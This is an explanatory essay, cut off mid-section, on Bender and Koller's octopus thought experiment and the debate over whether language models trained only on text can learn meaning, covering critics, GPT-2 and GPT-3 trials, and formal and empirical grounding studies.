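# Bender and Koller's octopus test: can language models learn meaning from form alone?

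## What is the octopus test, and what is it meant to show?

The octopus test is a thought experiment about whether a machine can learn what words mean from text alone. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, published it in July 2020 in *Climbing towards NLU*. NLU stands for natural language understanding, the effort to get computers to understand ordinary speech and writing. In the story, an octopus taps a telegraph cable and learns to imitate one of the two people using it, but fails when the other needs help with a bear. Bender and Koller use the story to illustrate their thesis that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning. The paper won the best theme paper award at that year's meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main conference,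 and people have argued about it ever since.

### The quarrel behind the paper

Language models in 2020 were neural networks trained to predict text. Google's BERT learned mainly by filling in hidden words, and OpenAI's GPT-2 by predicting the next word. Both were trained only on text, but they did well on tests that seemed to require a grasp of meaning, and researchers began to describe them as understanding language. BERT's creators wrote of training a model that "understands sentence relationships", and Google's publicity credited BERT with understanding the intent behind a search. Bender and Koller objected that such words are gross overclaims if they refer to anything like human understanding, and that authors who intend them as technical terms should define them. Some experiments supported their objection. BERT had scored suspiciously well on a test of argument comprehension, but its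 score fell to chance when Niven and Kao added negated versions of the items so that certain words no longer gave away the answer.

The paper grew out of a long Twitter thread in 2018. In *Learning Meaning in NLP*, a newsletter written the week after, Ruder (2018) described the question as whether a model that has seen only raw text can learn the meaning of a sentence. Ruder thought that predicting text provides some signal about meaning, but that a model needs further built-in assumptions to get a fuller notion of it. Bender told Quanta Magazine (2025) that she kept having the same dispute with people who insisted that language models really do understand, until Koller proposed settling it with a peer-reviewed paper, which she said "did not put an end to it."

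Bender and Koller's position is closer to Ruder's than their slogan suggests. They accept that BERT has probably learned something about meaning, in the sense that grammar reflects something about meaning. But they deny that this reflection is meaning itself, or that a model could progress from one to the other by training on more text.

### Form, intent and the two relations

Everything in the argument depends on how Bender and Koller use four terms. Form is any observable realization of language: marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the tongue or, in signed languages, of the hands. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve with an utterance, such as passing on a fact, getting someone to do something or simply being sociable. Intents concern something outside language, although that something may be abstract, like a bank account, or a situation the speaker has made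 up. Meaning is then the relation between the two. With E for the set of expressions and I for the set of intents, they write

M ⊆ E × I

which says that M is a set of pairs (e, i), each joining an expression e to an intent i that people can use it to evoke. To understand an utterance is to recover i from e.

Between the expression and the intent lies the standing meaning, also called conventional meaning: whatever an expression contributes in every context of use. A language such as English supplies a second relation,

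C ⊆ E × S

whose pairs (e, s) join each expression to its standing meaning s. Linguists disagree about what standing meanings are, and Bender and Koller do not take sides. They require only that s have an interpretation, for instance some way to test it for truth against a model of the world. C therefore reaches outside language too.

Take the sentence "It's raining" as e. Its standing meaning s is roughly that rain is falling at the place and time of speaking. The pair (e, s) belongs to C and stays the same whoever speaks, but the speaker's intent varies. A woman who says it to her husband as he leaves without a coat wants him to go back for one. A football coach who says it to the team may be calling off practice, and a farmer after a dry summer may only want to share the relief. M pairs e with each of these intents. The husband gets from e to s because he knows English. To get from s to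 his wife's intent, he also needs to know that he has no coat on, that she can see this, and that she would rather he stayed dry, none of which is in the sentence.

The last step can go wrong between competent speakers. In the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) gave the example of someone who wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. The other person says yes. The first person concludes that the second thinks the umbrella is a good idea, but the second objects that they never said so. Both understand that "yes" committed the speaker to the claim that it was raining, but they disagree about whether it also implied that the umbrella was a good idea.

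Bender and Koller argue that a learner given only form has too little signal to recover either M, the relation between expressions and speakers' intents, or C, the relation between expressions and their standing meanings, because both relations link language to something outside it. The claim about C is the bolder of the two, since standing meaning is by definition constant across uses, and a patient observer of text might hope to pick up on that constancy.

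### The octopus and the bear

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate uninhabited islands and type to each other by telegraph over an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O starts out with no English and cannot visit or see the islands, but he is very good at statistics. Over time he learns to predict B's replies to A with great accuracy. He notices that certain words appear in similar contexts and may conclude that they are roughly interchangeable. Yet if he were shown a coconut, a rope and a nail, he could not pick out the coconut.

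One day O grows lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. The test is whether A notices. Bender and Koller call this a weak form of the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether a person exchanging written messages with it can tell it from a human. O's task is easier than the machine's because A has no reason to be suspicious.

O may well pass as B in small talk. A and B have spent many evenings exchanging trivial notes about their day, and such messages are mostly social. A reply about the sunset has to be coherent and sound like B, but it doesn't have to match any particular facts about B's island, so O can write one using only patterns in earlier messages.

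Then A invents a coconut catapult. She sends detailed building instructions and asks how B's own attempt went and what could be better. Even if O could build things underwater, he could not try out the design, because he does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. But he can recognise that the message resembles older ones about mangos and nails, and recall that B often answered those with "Cool idea, great job!" He can send the same reply, and A might be quite happy with it.

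In the third message, A says that an angry bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks she has grabbed. Stock praise would not help her, because a good answer has to deal with those sticks and that bear, and O does not know that the words refer to them. Bender and Koller write that O would fail the test here, provided A survived long enough to notice the deception. They gave GPT-2 a similar plea and got no usable advice.

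According to Bender and Koller, A accepts "Cool idea, great job!" as a real answer to her catapult message because she supplies the meaning herself. People who produce English sentences usually intend something by them, so A assumes that this sender does too. She combines the standing meaning of the words in English with what she believes about B's mood and interests, and concludes that B likes the catapult, though nobody at the other end had that intent. Similarly, in the 1960s, users became attached to ELIZA, a simple conversation program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, even when they knew what it was. If listeners fill in meaning this readily, their impression that a reply makes sense is poor evidence about whatever produced it.

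That warning is fair, but it can be overused. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, wrote a long critical essay on the paper, *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), within weeks of its appearance. He points out that a sceptic could use the unreliability of human impressions to dismiss any performance, and that no evidence could then change the sceptic's mind.

Michael also corrects a common misreading. He takes the story to be an illustration, but many people at the conference treated it as a measuring instrument and quibbled with the details, asking whether B might never have heard of bears or whether real friends also send vague replies. Bender and Koller hold on other grounds that O lacks meaning and predict its failure as a result; they do not infer the lack of meaning from the failure. Bender said much the same in the conference chat, where she explained that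 the story was meant to show what is missing from O's input and that the exact circumstances in which O could fool A didn't matter. This makes the story harder to attack on its details, but it also means the story proves nothing by itself. The bear scene offers no argument against a reader who thinks a clever enough octopus could have helped with the bear.

### Java programs and unpaired photographs

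Another weakness of the bear scene, which Bender and Koller acknowledge, is that it tests several things at once. Giving advice on improvised weapons takes reasoning and some inventiveness as well as knowledge of what "stick" refers to, so even a person who knows English perfectly might have nothing helpful to say. Bender and Koller therefore add two stricter cases that don't require creativity.

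In one thought experiment, someone trains a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. Java is a programming language designed to be unambiguous, so the gap between standing meaning and speaker's intent hardly arises. The meaning of a program e is the function i that turns its inputs into its outputs when a computer runs it. If the program doubles a number, e is the program's text and i is doubling. The training data contain only the code, with no compiler, machine instructions, or sample inputs and outputs. The experimenter may use any kind of model and train it for any length of time. The model then has to run a program and give the correct output.

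In the other case, the model trains on a large body of English text and a very large collection of photographs, but nothing indicates which text goes with which photograph. It is then tested on a photograph and a question such as "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?", where the answer is a number. In another test question, the model is told that Kim saw the photograph and said "What a cute dog!", and it has to mark the region that Kim found cute.

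Bender and Koller say that both tests are ridiculous and patently unfair, given what the models had to learn from. But someone who knows what Java programs mean can run them, and someone who knows what English sentences mean can answer questions about a picture. If it seems absurd to expect either from the models, they argue, the reason must be that the training data left out the connection between form and meaning.

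The photograph case is the more revealing of the two. The model has seen many photographs of dogs and many uses of the word "dog", and lacks only the pairing between them. Bender and Koller's verdict that the task is hopeless therefore rests on the assumption, which they do not defend at length, that relations among words do not resemble relations among images closely enough for a learner to match the two unaided. Whether this is true is an empirical question that intuition does not settle.

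### Children, dictionaries and the Chinese room

Bender and Koller argue that research does not support the common objection that children learn to talk just by listening. Patricia Kuhl found that infants in English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart after brief sessions with a live Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Dare Baldwin found that toddlers of 18 to 20 months picked up a new word from a person who was attending to the same object as they were, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. Psychologists call it joint attention when a child and an adult look at the same thing and each is aware that the other is doing so.

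These findings are good evidence about children, and they refute the idea that a child is like a language model trained on less text. They are weaker support for Bender and Koller's thesis. Kuhl's infants were learning to distinguish sounds, which are part of form, so the result shows that babies need interaction even to learn what Bender and Koller think a machine can learn without it. Television also supplies pictures along with speech, so infants who learn nothing from it are held back by a lack of interaction. It does not follow that a different sort of learner, with vastly more text, would fail too.

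One of the octopus test's two well-known philosophical predecessors is John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following rules in books. To those outside, the room appears to understand Chinese, but Searle holds that nothing in it does. The two arguments differ, though many readers have treated them as the same. Searle grants that the room behaves perfectly and denies that this is enough for understanding, whereas Bender and Koller predict that the octopus's behaviour will break down. Searle also doesn't rule out that a fluent Chinese speaker wrote the books, in which case knowledge of meaning went into them, while O has to work out his own rules from the messages. According to Michael, the octopus story concerns what a learning system would need in its training data, and Searle's concerns whether a machine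 that follows rules can think at all.

The symbol grounding problem, named by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad in 1990, is closer in spirit to the octopus test. Suppose a person who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry explains unfamiliar words with more unfamiliar words, so the learner could memorise the whole book without finding out that any of the words is about horses. Somewhere a symbol has to connect to something that is not a symbol, and whatever makes that connection is called grounding. Bender and Koller's thesis amounts to Harnad's problem applied to a learner with an enormous library instead of a dictionary. A library also contains stories, quarrels, recipes and accounts of what happened next, and much of the later debate is about whether this difference matters.

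### What the thesis leaves out

Bender and Koller's thesis is narrower than many of their critics and admirers have noticed. It applies only to language models, which they define as systems trained only to predict strings of text. It does not cover a system that also learns from photographs, sound, or records of conversations marked for whether the speakers succeeded. Bender and Koller think such a system could learn meaning to the extent that its data represent what speakers intended. A fluent chatbot is therefore not a counterexample if it was also trained on images or on people's ratings of its answers.

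They also exempt datasets that people have labelled. In one common kind, each item is a pair of sentences with a label for whether the first entails the second. The label is a string like any other, but someone has declared that it stands for a relation of meaning, and a model might learn some aspects of meaning from that. Bender and Koller are less definite about cues such as "tl;dr", which internet users write before a short summary and which GPT-2's developers used to make it summarise. They write that one could say that the cue adds a signal beyond form, or that the model finds summaries without understanding them.

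The exemption for unit tests is the most awkward. A unit test is code that checks other code by stating which output a given input should produce. Java code on GitHub contains many unit tests, so the training data in the Java case include some inputs and outputs, written in Java, though they were supposed to contain none. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, provided its developer has equipped it to recognise and interpret them, which they count as partial grounding. Yet the tests are form by the paper's own definition, so if a learner could discover their role without help, some of the form in the training data would also serve as grounding. Later formal results deal with this case.

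Bender and Koller's argument is meant to hold however much text is available. The octopus, O, may listen for as long as he likes, and their Java example sets no limit on the amount of code. To the suggestion that enough text would at least let O reply convincingly, they answer that people constantly form new intents about a changing world, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and reply. They are right that O could not memorise them all. But O is supposed to be brilliant at finding patterns, so he can produce replies he has never seen, much as someone who has learned to add does not need a list of sums. Michael puts the objection as many readers felt it. If O only ever has to produce strings of text, why should it be impossible in principle to learn the function that describes what B would say?

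### Three claims in one thesis

That objection concerns behaviour, and treating it as an objection to everything in the paper causes a lot of confusion. Bender and Koller make three claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

The behavioural claim is that a system trained only on form will fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, a guide to teaching the debate, restates it for students as a prediction that complicated enough questions will expose the octopus. The prediction is cautious because it specifies no particular test or date. One good answer about a bear therefore cannot refute it, though it would become steadily less believable if text-only models kept passing whatever tests people devised.

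Bender and Koller's thesis is that form carries too little signal for any learner to recover meaning from it. Their prediction that a text-only system will eventually fail in conversation follows only with the added premise that nobody can converse well enough for long enough without grasping meaning. If such a system never failed, they would have to give up either the thesis or the premise. They faced a small version of this choice over programs that learn to translate from separate piles of text in two languages, with no translated examples. They wrote that if these programs ever matched ordinary translation systems, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, and the surprising consequence of their argument would be that accurate translation does not require understanding. They would thus keep the thesis and give up the assumption that performing well requires understanding.

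The remaining claim is that meaning is a link between expressions and something outside language. Bender and Koller offer this as a working definition, as general as they could make it. Someone who thinks a word's meaning is its place in a network of other concepts will not accept it, and on that view text may contain much of what there is to learn. Others accept that words must connect to the world but doubt that the connection has to pass through a speaker's intentions, as it does in M.

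## Do language models fail where the octopus was supposed to fail?

In December 2019, before publishing the bear scene, Bender and Koller typed A's plea into an online demonstration of GPT-2, which returned "You're not going to get away with this!" GPT-2 continues whatever text it receives, so they also gave it the opening of a story in which a man called Robinson shouts that a bear is chasing him and that he has only some sticks, and a survivalist begins to tell him what to do. They printed the first five continuations. In one, the survivalist tells Robinson to punch the bear with a stick, run to the store, wait until the bear has gone and then give her all the sticks. In another, the advice is to hold the sticks over one's head to stop the heart and take away fear.

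Bender and Koller concluded that GPT-2 had learned which activities go with bears and sticks in text, but wrote useless advice because it did not know what the words meant. GPT-2's output supports the first claim. The second is only one possible explanation, since a small model might also give bad advice because it has learned too little from its text. One trial of one model cannot show which explanation is right.

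In their other trial, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals". Four of its five continuations gave a number (seven, six, ten and five), and the fifth became a scene between fictional characters. They treated arithmetic as a small world outside language, and wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", or any language model trained only on text. This is the paper's most exact prediction, and it was already false when the conference met in July 2020.

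### Sums that nobody had written down

OpenAI had published GPT-3 in May. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 774 million in the GPT-2 that Bender and Koller used, but it learned in the same way. OpenAI's researchers tested it "few-shot", giving it some worked sums and a new one in the prompt without changing its parameters. GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions right and about 80% of three-digit ones. With no worked examples it still got about 77% of the two-digit additions right, so the examples do not explain the skill.

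Copying doesn't explain GPT-3's arithmetic. Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti had described GPT-3 as a blind imitator of its training text. *Imitating Imitation*, a reply to them, points out that the training data contained no list of all the three-digit sums. OpenAI searched the data for 2,000 three-digit subtraction problems from its test and found two of them. GPT-3 answered about 94% of such problems correctly.

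Bender and Koller replied that O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. But GPT-3 correctly answered subtraction problems that it had almost never seen, which suggests that it had picked up a rule. Its accuracy on addition, however, fell to about a quarter with four-digit numbers and to less than a tenth with five, whereas a child who has learned to carry can keep going, if slowly. GPT-3 had learned something more general than a table of sums but less general than addition, so Bender and Koller may still be right to suspect that O's patterns would fail at some point.

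Larger and differently trained models have since done much harder mathematics than sums. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the proof-checking software, certified the result in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis".

A defender of Bender and Koller can reply that arithmetic was a bad example, because numbers have no look or smell and text may contain most of what there is to know about how they relate. That is a reasonable concession, but it means their prediction has to rest on the bear example.

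### The bear again

The blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of Bender and Koller's prompts on GPT-3 in 2020. According to Michael's essay *To Dissect an Octopus*, the model got the arithmetic right and, with careful prompting, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Michael was not much impressed, because a correspondent that needs careful prompting would be little help to a woman being chased by a bear. Michael also suspected that GPT-3 was roughly reproducing the National Park Service's advice to visitors, while B is supposed to think through a situation that is new to him.

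In *GPT-3*, a long web page of trials, Branwen defends coaxing by arguing that good output can prove a model knows something, but bad output can't prove that it doesn't, because another prompt may work. This is partly right, since a model that continues text may continue a cry for help as if it were the start of a comic story. But a person who keeps trying prompts knows what a good answer looks like and stops on reaching one, so the result is partly the person's doing. How much depends on the number of attempts. For poems, Branwen had to read 50 to 100 outputs from the largest GPT-2 to find one worth showing, but only three to five from GPT-3. If GPT-3 produced good bear advice at a similar rate, selection would explain little of the improvement, although A, who is facing the bear, gets only one reply.

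Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two prominent critics of the claims made for language models, wrote a set of commonsense problems for GPT-3. Douglas Summers-Stay ran them in August 2020 because OpenAI would not give Marcus and Davis access. Marcus and Davis counted 71 of the 157 results as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed (*Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, 2022). GPT-3 did better than it should have if it had learned nothing useful about the world from text, but much worse than it should have if it could stand in for B.

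### Why GPT-3 is a fairer test than its successors

In a second round described in the same report, the blogger Scott Alexander gave six of the failed prompts to the version of GPT-3 available in 2022, which answered four correctly, one questionably and one wrongly. By then, OpenAI was also training its models on people's judgements of their answers. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) reports that the economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with one's eyes closed. GPT-3 first said yes, because spiral stairs curve outwards, and on further tries it said no, said yes again, and asked whether Smith had a TV. Smith concluded that it did not know what any of the words meant. But once a model is also trained on human judgements, a better answer given later is no longer evidence of what a model can learn from text alone.

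Today's assistants are even less like the octopus, because their developers also train them on images, human ratings and tasks whose answers a program can check. Bender and Koller's argument doesn't apply to systems that learn from more than form. Like many people, Guerzhoy lists GPT-4 and Claude 3 alongside GPT-2 as counterparts of the octopus, but human ratings helped shape both of the newer models. Bender and Koller can therefore credit the extra training if an assistant handles the bear well, and their critics can't blame a poor answer on a lack of such training.

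Bender and Koller's question was also very probably in the training data of any recent model, since their prompt has been on the web since 2020, along with essays that discuss it and describe a good answer. The original GPT-3 avoids both problems. It was trained on text alone, and its training data ended in October 2019, two months before Bender and Koller wrote their prompts.

### An octopus with a library

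Even the original GPT-3 had a large advantage over O. The octopus overheard two people chatting, while GPT-3 was trained on encyclopedias, survival manuals, news reports of bear attacks and many novels. If A and B had never mentioned bears, O would fail because he had no information about them, and a person who had never heard of bears would be in a similar position. His failure would not be evidence about what can be learned from form in general.

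Suppose instead that the cable carried a library's worth of text. O could then read that bears outrun people, that a long stick keeps an animal further off than a short one, and that people who make themselves look large and shout sometimes frighten a bear away. O could combine these sentences into advice without ever having seen a stick. Bender and Koller say that the task needs an accurate mapping between words and real things, but A is holding the sticks and can do that mapping when the reply arrives. B cannot see the sticks either, but has experience with sticks and animals that O lacks. The practical question is therefore how much of what people learn from such experience they also write down. They surely leave some of it out, because it is too obvious to mention or too hard to put into words.

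Bender and Koller can reply that a library is only more form, and that their thesis does not depend on the amount of form. This reply supports their thesis about meaning, but it gives less support to their prediction that O will be caught, because that prediction depends heavily on what the text contains.

Michael suspects that Bender and Koller's real concern is how a system arrives at its answers. Khandelwal and colleagues improved a language model's text prediction by having it look up similar passages in its training data. A big enough system like this might answer most requests for help with a bear by recall, and Bender and Koller would still deny that it understood. Michael therefore suggests testing how well a model generalises from a limited or controlled body of training data, which would expose a system that relies on having seen nearly everything. He also warns that O, who observes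 but never intervenes, may mistake a habit of A and B for a law of the world, and go wrong when rare events become common.

### Can any test settle it?

In the conference chat, Monojit Choudhury summed up the behavioural claim as the view that some test will always distinguish a form-based system from one that grasps meaning. Koller agreed, adding that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" the learner. Michael points out that this view commits its holders to very little, since no number of passed tests can refute it.

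Failures are weak evidence too, because a model's test may not match its training. O learns to predict B and then has to imitate B, so his test matches his training. GPT-2 learned to predict web pages, but Bender and Koller tested whether it gave true and helpful answers, which web pages often don't. Michael calls this going "out-of-task". He cites Allyson Ettinger, who asked BERT to fill the blank in "A robin is not a _____" and found that its top guesses were "robin" and "bird". BERT could give these answers even if it understood "not", because it was trained to guess the missing word, and people are more likely to mention odd things than obvious ones, which is why "black sheep" is such a common phrase. Michael even says that a model that had reconstructed a human being atom by atom would still fail a test of whether its predicted text was true.

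In a test closer to GPT-3's training, OpenAI asked people to tell the model's news articles from real ones. They were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Bender answered that human abilities surely extend far beyond journalistic prose. She is right that the test is weak, since readers couldn't question the writer or raise a new subject. But the result shows that a model's failures may disappear when the task is close to what it learned to do.

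Sceptics have changed their standard for understanding before. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a system must decide which noun a pronoun refers to in sentences where only common sense seems to settle it. At a meeting in 2015, someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of the challenge's proposers, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She replied that the challenge would not be "the test we thought it was". Systems later scored above 90% while failing other tests of understanding, so she was right in that instance. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) finds that the octopus test, when actually used as a test, has severe drawbacks much like those of Turing's original test.

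Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, object that an octopus who breaks into a conversation out of loneliness must already have some idea of communication and want to take part in it, so he is a strange model of a learner that starts with only form. The objection is fair, but the story is easy to repair, since a storm could cut the cable and a machine could send the replies. Their other objection is more serious. They accept that no language model will, by itself, carry out instructions in the physical world or recognise a real bear, but they consider these skills separate from mastery of language, which they think a model could in principle acquire to a degree similar to a human's. The distinction seems right for the bear message, because A asks for words, and a person too ill to lift a stick could still give her good advice.

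### What Bender says now

Bender has not softened her position. In 2021 she and three co-authors, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, gave the debate its best-known phrase when they called a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings together bits of language according to how often they go together, without any reference to meaning. Two years later, with ChatGPT in wide use, Bender (2023), in *ChatGP-why*, still used the difference between form and meaning to explain why language models don't "understand". The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports a lecture at Harvey Mudd College in which she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random stock answers.

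This cannot be literally true, because someone guessing the sum of two two-digit numbers would be right about once in a hundred tries, and GPT-3 was right every time. Bender may mean that training rewards likely text, so a model's output is true only when the likely text happens to be true. That is a sensible warning about the original GPT-3, but it applies less to models that developers also train on checked answers.

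In reply to people who say that humans are parrots too, Bender told the radio programme The Pulse, in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, that people do reuse one another's phrases, but because the phrases mean something to them, and with communicative intent. No test score could refute this argument, because it isn't about accuracy.

In a May 2026 post, Bender wrote that the octopus paper offers an argument, not an empirical hypothesis. This fairly describes its main thesis, and others had already read it that way. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) observes that under Bender and Koller's definition, a translation program could consult a rich internal model of the world and still count as working without meaning if it had built that model from language alone. It also complains that later papers cite Bender and Koller as if they had found a flaw in particular models that better training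 might fix.

Bender and Koller's 2020 paper makes predictions about behaviour as well as a claim about meaning. It predicts that a system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough test, that the octopus's use of language would eventually diverge from a real speaker's, and that no pure language model would be able to add three and five. The last prediction was wrong. Bender can keep the thesis about meaning by giving up the premise that conversation eventually exposes a speaker who hasn't learned it, but then the bear scene no longer supports her.

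She also accepts in her post that models trained on both images and text may meet the paper's definition of meaning, though in an "extremely thin" way. The paper had left this possibility open in 2020. A captioned photograph connects the word "bear" to something outside language, but shows little of what the caption's writer wanted to achieve.

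## Can a system recover meaning from text alone?

Bender and Koller's main thesis is about what text contains, so a chatbot's answers are only indirect evidence for or against it. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) addressed the thesis more directly by treating it as a problem in the theory of computation. They began with unit tests, the exception that complicates the Java case.

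### Learning by comparison

A programmer who sets x to 3 and then asserts that x equals 3 expects the check to pass. A reader who knew nothing about programming might work out something about values from many such lines. Merrill and colleagues idealise such checks as assertion queries. The learner picks two expressions and a context (the text around them) and finds out whether the two have the same value there. In a language of sums, a query about "2+6" and "5+3" would return yes. Real models are limited to the assertions that programmers happened to write. Merrill and colleagues deliberately give the learner more than this, so that if it still fails, more text would not have helped.

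They call success "emulation," which requires two programs. The first can make queries and assigns a label to every expression. The second takes two labels and a context and, without making queries, determines whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. It must be right for all expressions in all contexts. The same two programs must also work for every language in a given family, because the language is not specified in advance.

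Emulation succeeds if every expression has the same value wherever it can occur. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and compares the given expression with each until it finds one with the same value. That string's position in the list becomes the expression's label, so "2+6" and "5+3" are both labelled with the position of "8". The search always ends because the list includes the expression itself.

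This learner sorts expressions into groups but does not learn what the groups stand for. It can group "2+6" with "8" but could not count out eight coconuts. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning is the object a word refers to, a system without grounding cannot recover it. They ask whether such a system could at least reproduce the relations among meanings.

### The hidden number

In most languages, the value of expressions such as "x" or "she" changes with the context. Merrill and colleagues built a family of small programming languages in which this makes emulation impossible. Each language has a number m, which may be any whole number or infinity and is not given in the text. Each program supplies a number n and a function that returns True if n is less than m. The learner has to work out in which programs the function has the same value as the word "True".

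Suppose that m is infinite, so every query returns "same". The learner has to stop making queries at some point. Suppose the largest n it has tried is 1,000. If m had been 1,001, the learner would have received the same answers, because 1,000 is less than 1,001. It therefore produces the same labels, and later the same verdicts, in both cases. But in a program where n is 1,001, the correct verdicts differ, because 1,001 is less than infinity but not less than 1,001. The learner must be wrong about one of the two languages. If the largest n it had tried were a million, the same problem would arise at 1,000,001.

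The result is correct, but it depends on a very strict standard. A single error in one of infinitely many contexts counts as failure, although people who understand a language make mistakes too. The numbers must also have no upper limit. If no program uses an n above a million, the learner can ask about 500,000 and then keep halving the range. After about 20 queries, it has either found m or established that m is too large to matter. Merrill and colleagues mention this binary search in a footnote. They also say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder.

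There is a more basic reason not to read the theorem as support for Bender and Koller. A programmer with a working computer could run the program for n = 1,000, but she would learn only what the query already gives. After any finite number of runs, she could not tell 1,001 from infinity either. The theorem shows that finite evidence cannot settle an infinite rule, and this limit also applies to learners who can see and touch things.

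In an appendix, Merrill and colleagues extend the positive result to other relations, including entailment, which holds when the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another. The label then becomes a table of comparisons with earlier strings, whose size grows exponentially with the length of the expression. Later work did not use queries. In 2022 Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen proved that a perfect model of text would contain judgements of entailment, provided that writers avoid redundancy. Someone who has written that all the bears left has little reason to add that some of them left, so the rarity of the addition suggests that the first sentence entails it. When Merrill and others tested this on real models in 2024, the probabilities predicted entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the theory. They suspect that people repeat and explain themselves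 more often than the theory allows for. In either direction, the link means that unlabelled text carries traces of standing meaning.

### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tried a small version of the Java case on a real network. Their programs steer a robot around an eight-by-eight grid with five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Before each program, the training text gave five pairs of grids, written out square by square, showing the situation before and after the program ran. The network had 350 million parameters and learned only to predict the next symbol. After training, 92.4% of the programs it wrote for new sets of grids produced the required results.

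Jin and Rinard tested whether the network kept track of the robot by training probes, small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. As the network generated each command, the probes predicted where the robot would be by then, which way it would be facing and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The training text never showed these intermediate states. The simplest probe scored 63% and the most complex 82%. Over the second half of training, the scores rose in step with the network's ability to write correct programs.

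A probe could get such scores even if the network merely stored the list of commands, because the probe might learn to carry them out itself. Jin and Rinard therefore changed what the commands meant, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward and "move" turned it left. They worked out where the robot would have gone and trained new probes to read those positions from the same network activity. If the network had stored only the list, the new probes would have done as well as the old ones. Instead, the simplest probe's score fell to 53% and the most complex probe's to 76%. The network's activity fits the real meanings better than the invented ones, although the small drop for the most complex probe suggests that it was doing much of the interpreting.

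This text was not pure form in Bender and Koller's sense, because the grids are inputs and outputs, like those in unit tests, and so amount to partial grounding. But the experiment undermines the condition that a developer must equip the learner to interpret such inputs and outputs, since nobody told the network which symbols made up a grid or what grids had to do with programs. The task was easy, though. Every example had the same layout, and the language has no variables, so nothing like the hidden m could arise. Much larger models have since learned to write working software, but their training data mix code with manuals, tests and error messages, which makes it hard to tell which of these they needed.

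### Colours from words

Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that researchers should look for grounding in a model's internal states rather than rule it out because of the model's training data. If the states of a text-only model stood in the same relations to one another as the states of a system that had seen the world, any calculation that system could carry out would have a counterpart in the text-only model. Pavlick sets aside Merrill and colleagues' proof because it treats meaning as reference, a view she thinks does not fit current accounts of meaning in people.

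Colour is a good test because psychologists have charted which colours look alike to people. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared such a chart with the activity of BERT and two similar models when they processed colour words. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activity. Words with other senses, such as "orange" and "violet", fit this pattern less well, which Pavlick welcomes because a word's role in language should reflect more than how something looks. The study shows that text contains some of the structure of colour. It doesn't show that a learner could work out unaided which word names which colour, because Abdou and colleagues knew the pairings from the start.

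Roma Patel and Pavlick asked how much help a learner would need. Someone lost in the woods who is told where north and east are can work out south and west. Similarly, a model whose colour words already stand in the right relations to each other should need only a few examples to place the rest. The largest models did this significantly better than chance, though far from perfectly. After seeing examples of the primary and secondary colours and 54 shades of pink and red, a model could find the right word for a distant colour such as navy. It did something similar with spatial directions.

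Pavlick's group also connected a text-only model to an image model through a simple linear mapping fitted on captioned pictures. The text-only model could then describe new photographs. When the image model had been trained without any language, the descriptions were rough. In one, the text-only model called a tennis racket a baseball bat. Both experiments used paired examples, so neither meets Bender and Koller's challenge. But they do suggest that a model may learn most of how concepts relate to each other from text, and lack only a handful of links between those concepts and the world.

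### Matching photographs to words without pairs

The photograph case allows no reference points at all. Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist and philosopher, argued in 2023 that the task is not hopeless. People write about mountains, trails and camping together because they come across them together, so both text and photographs reflect how things occur in the world. If the patterns in the two have the same structure, a learner could use it to match words to photographs. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) adopt this explanation in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, a survey of such matches.

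Suppose, for example, that a text model puts "cat" and "dog" 2 units apart, "dog" and "aeroplane" 8, and "cat" and "aeroplane" 9. An image model has sorted its pictures into groups X, Y and Z, with X and Y 9 units apart, X and Z 8, and Y and Z 2. The distances match only if X contains the aeroplanes, Y the cats and Z the dogs. If all three distances had been equal, every assignment would have matched, and the learner could not have told which was right.

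This had already worked between languages. As Ramidi and Scharp describe, Lample and colleagues aligned words across language pairs such as English and Italian without a dictionary, and did as well as or better than methods that used one. Their method translates single words and connects text only to other text, whereas connecting text to pictures is harder.

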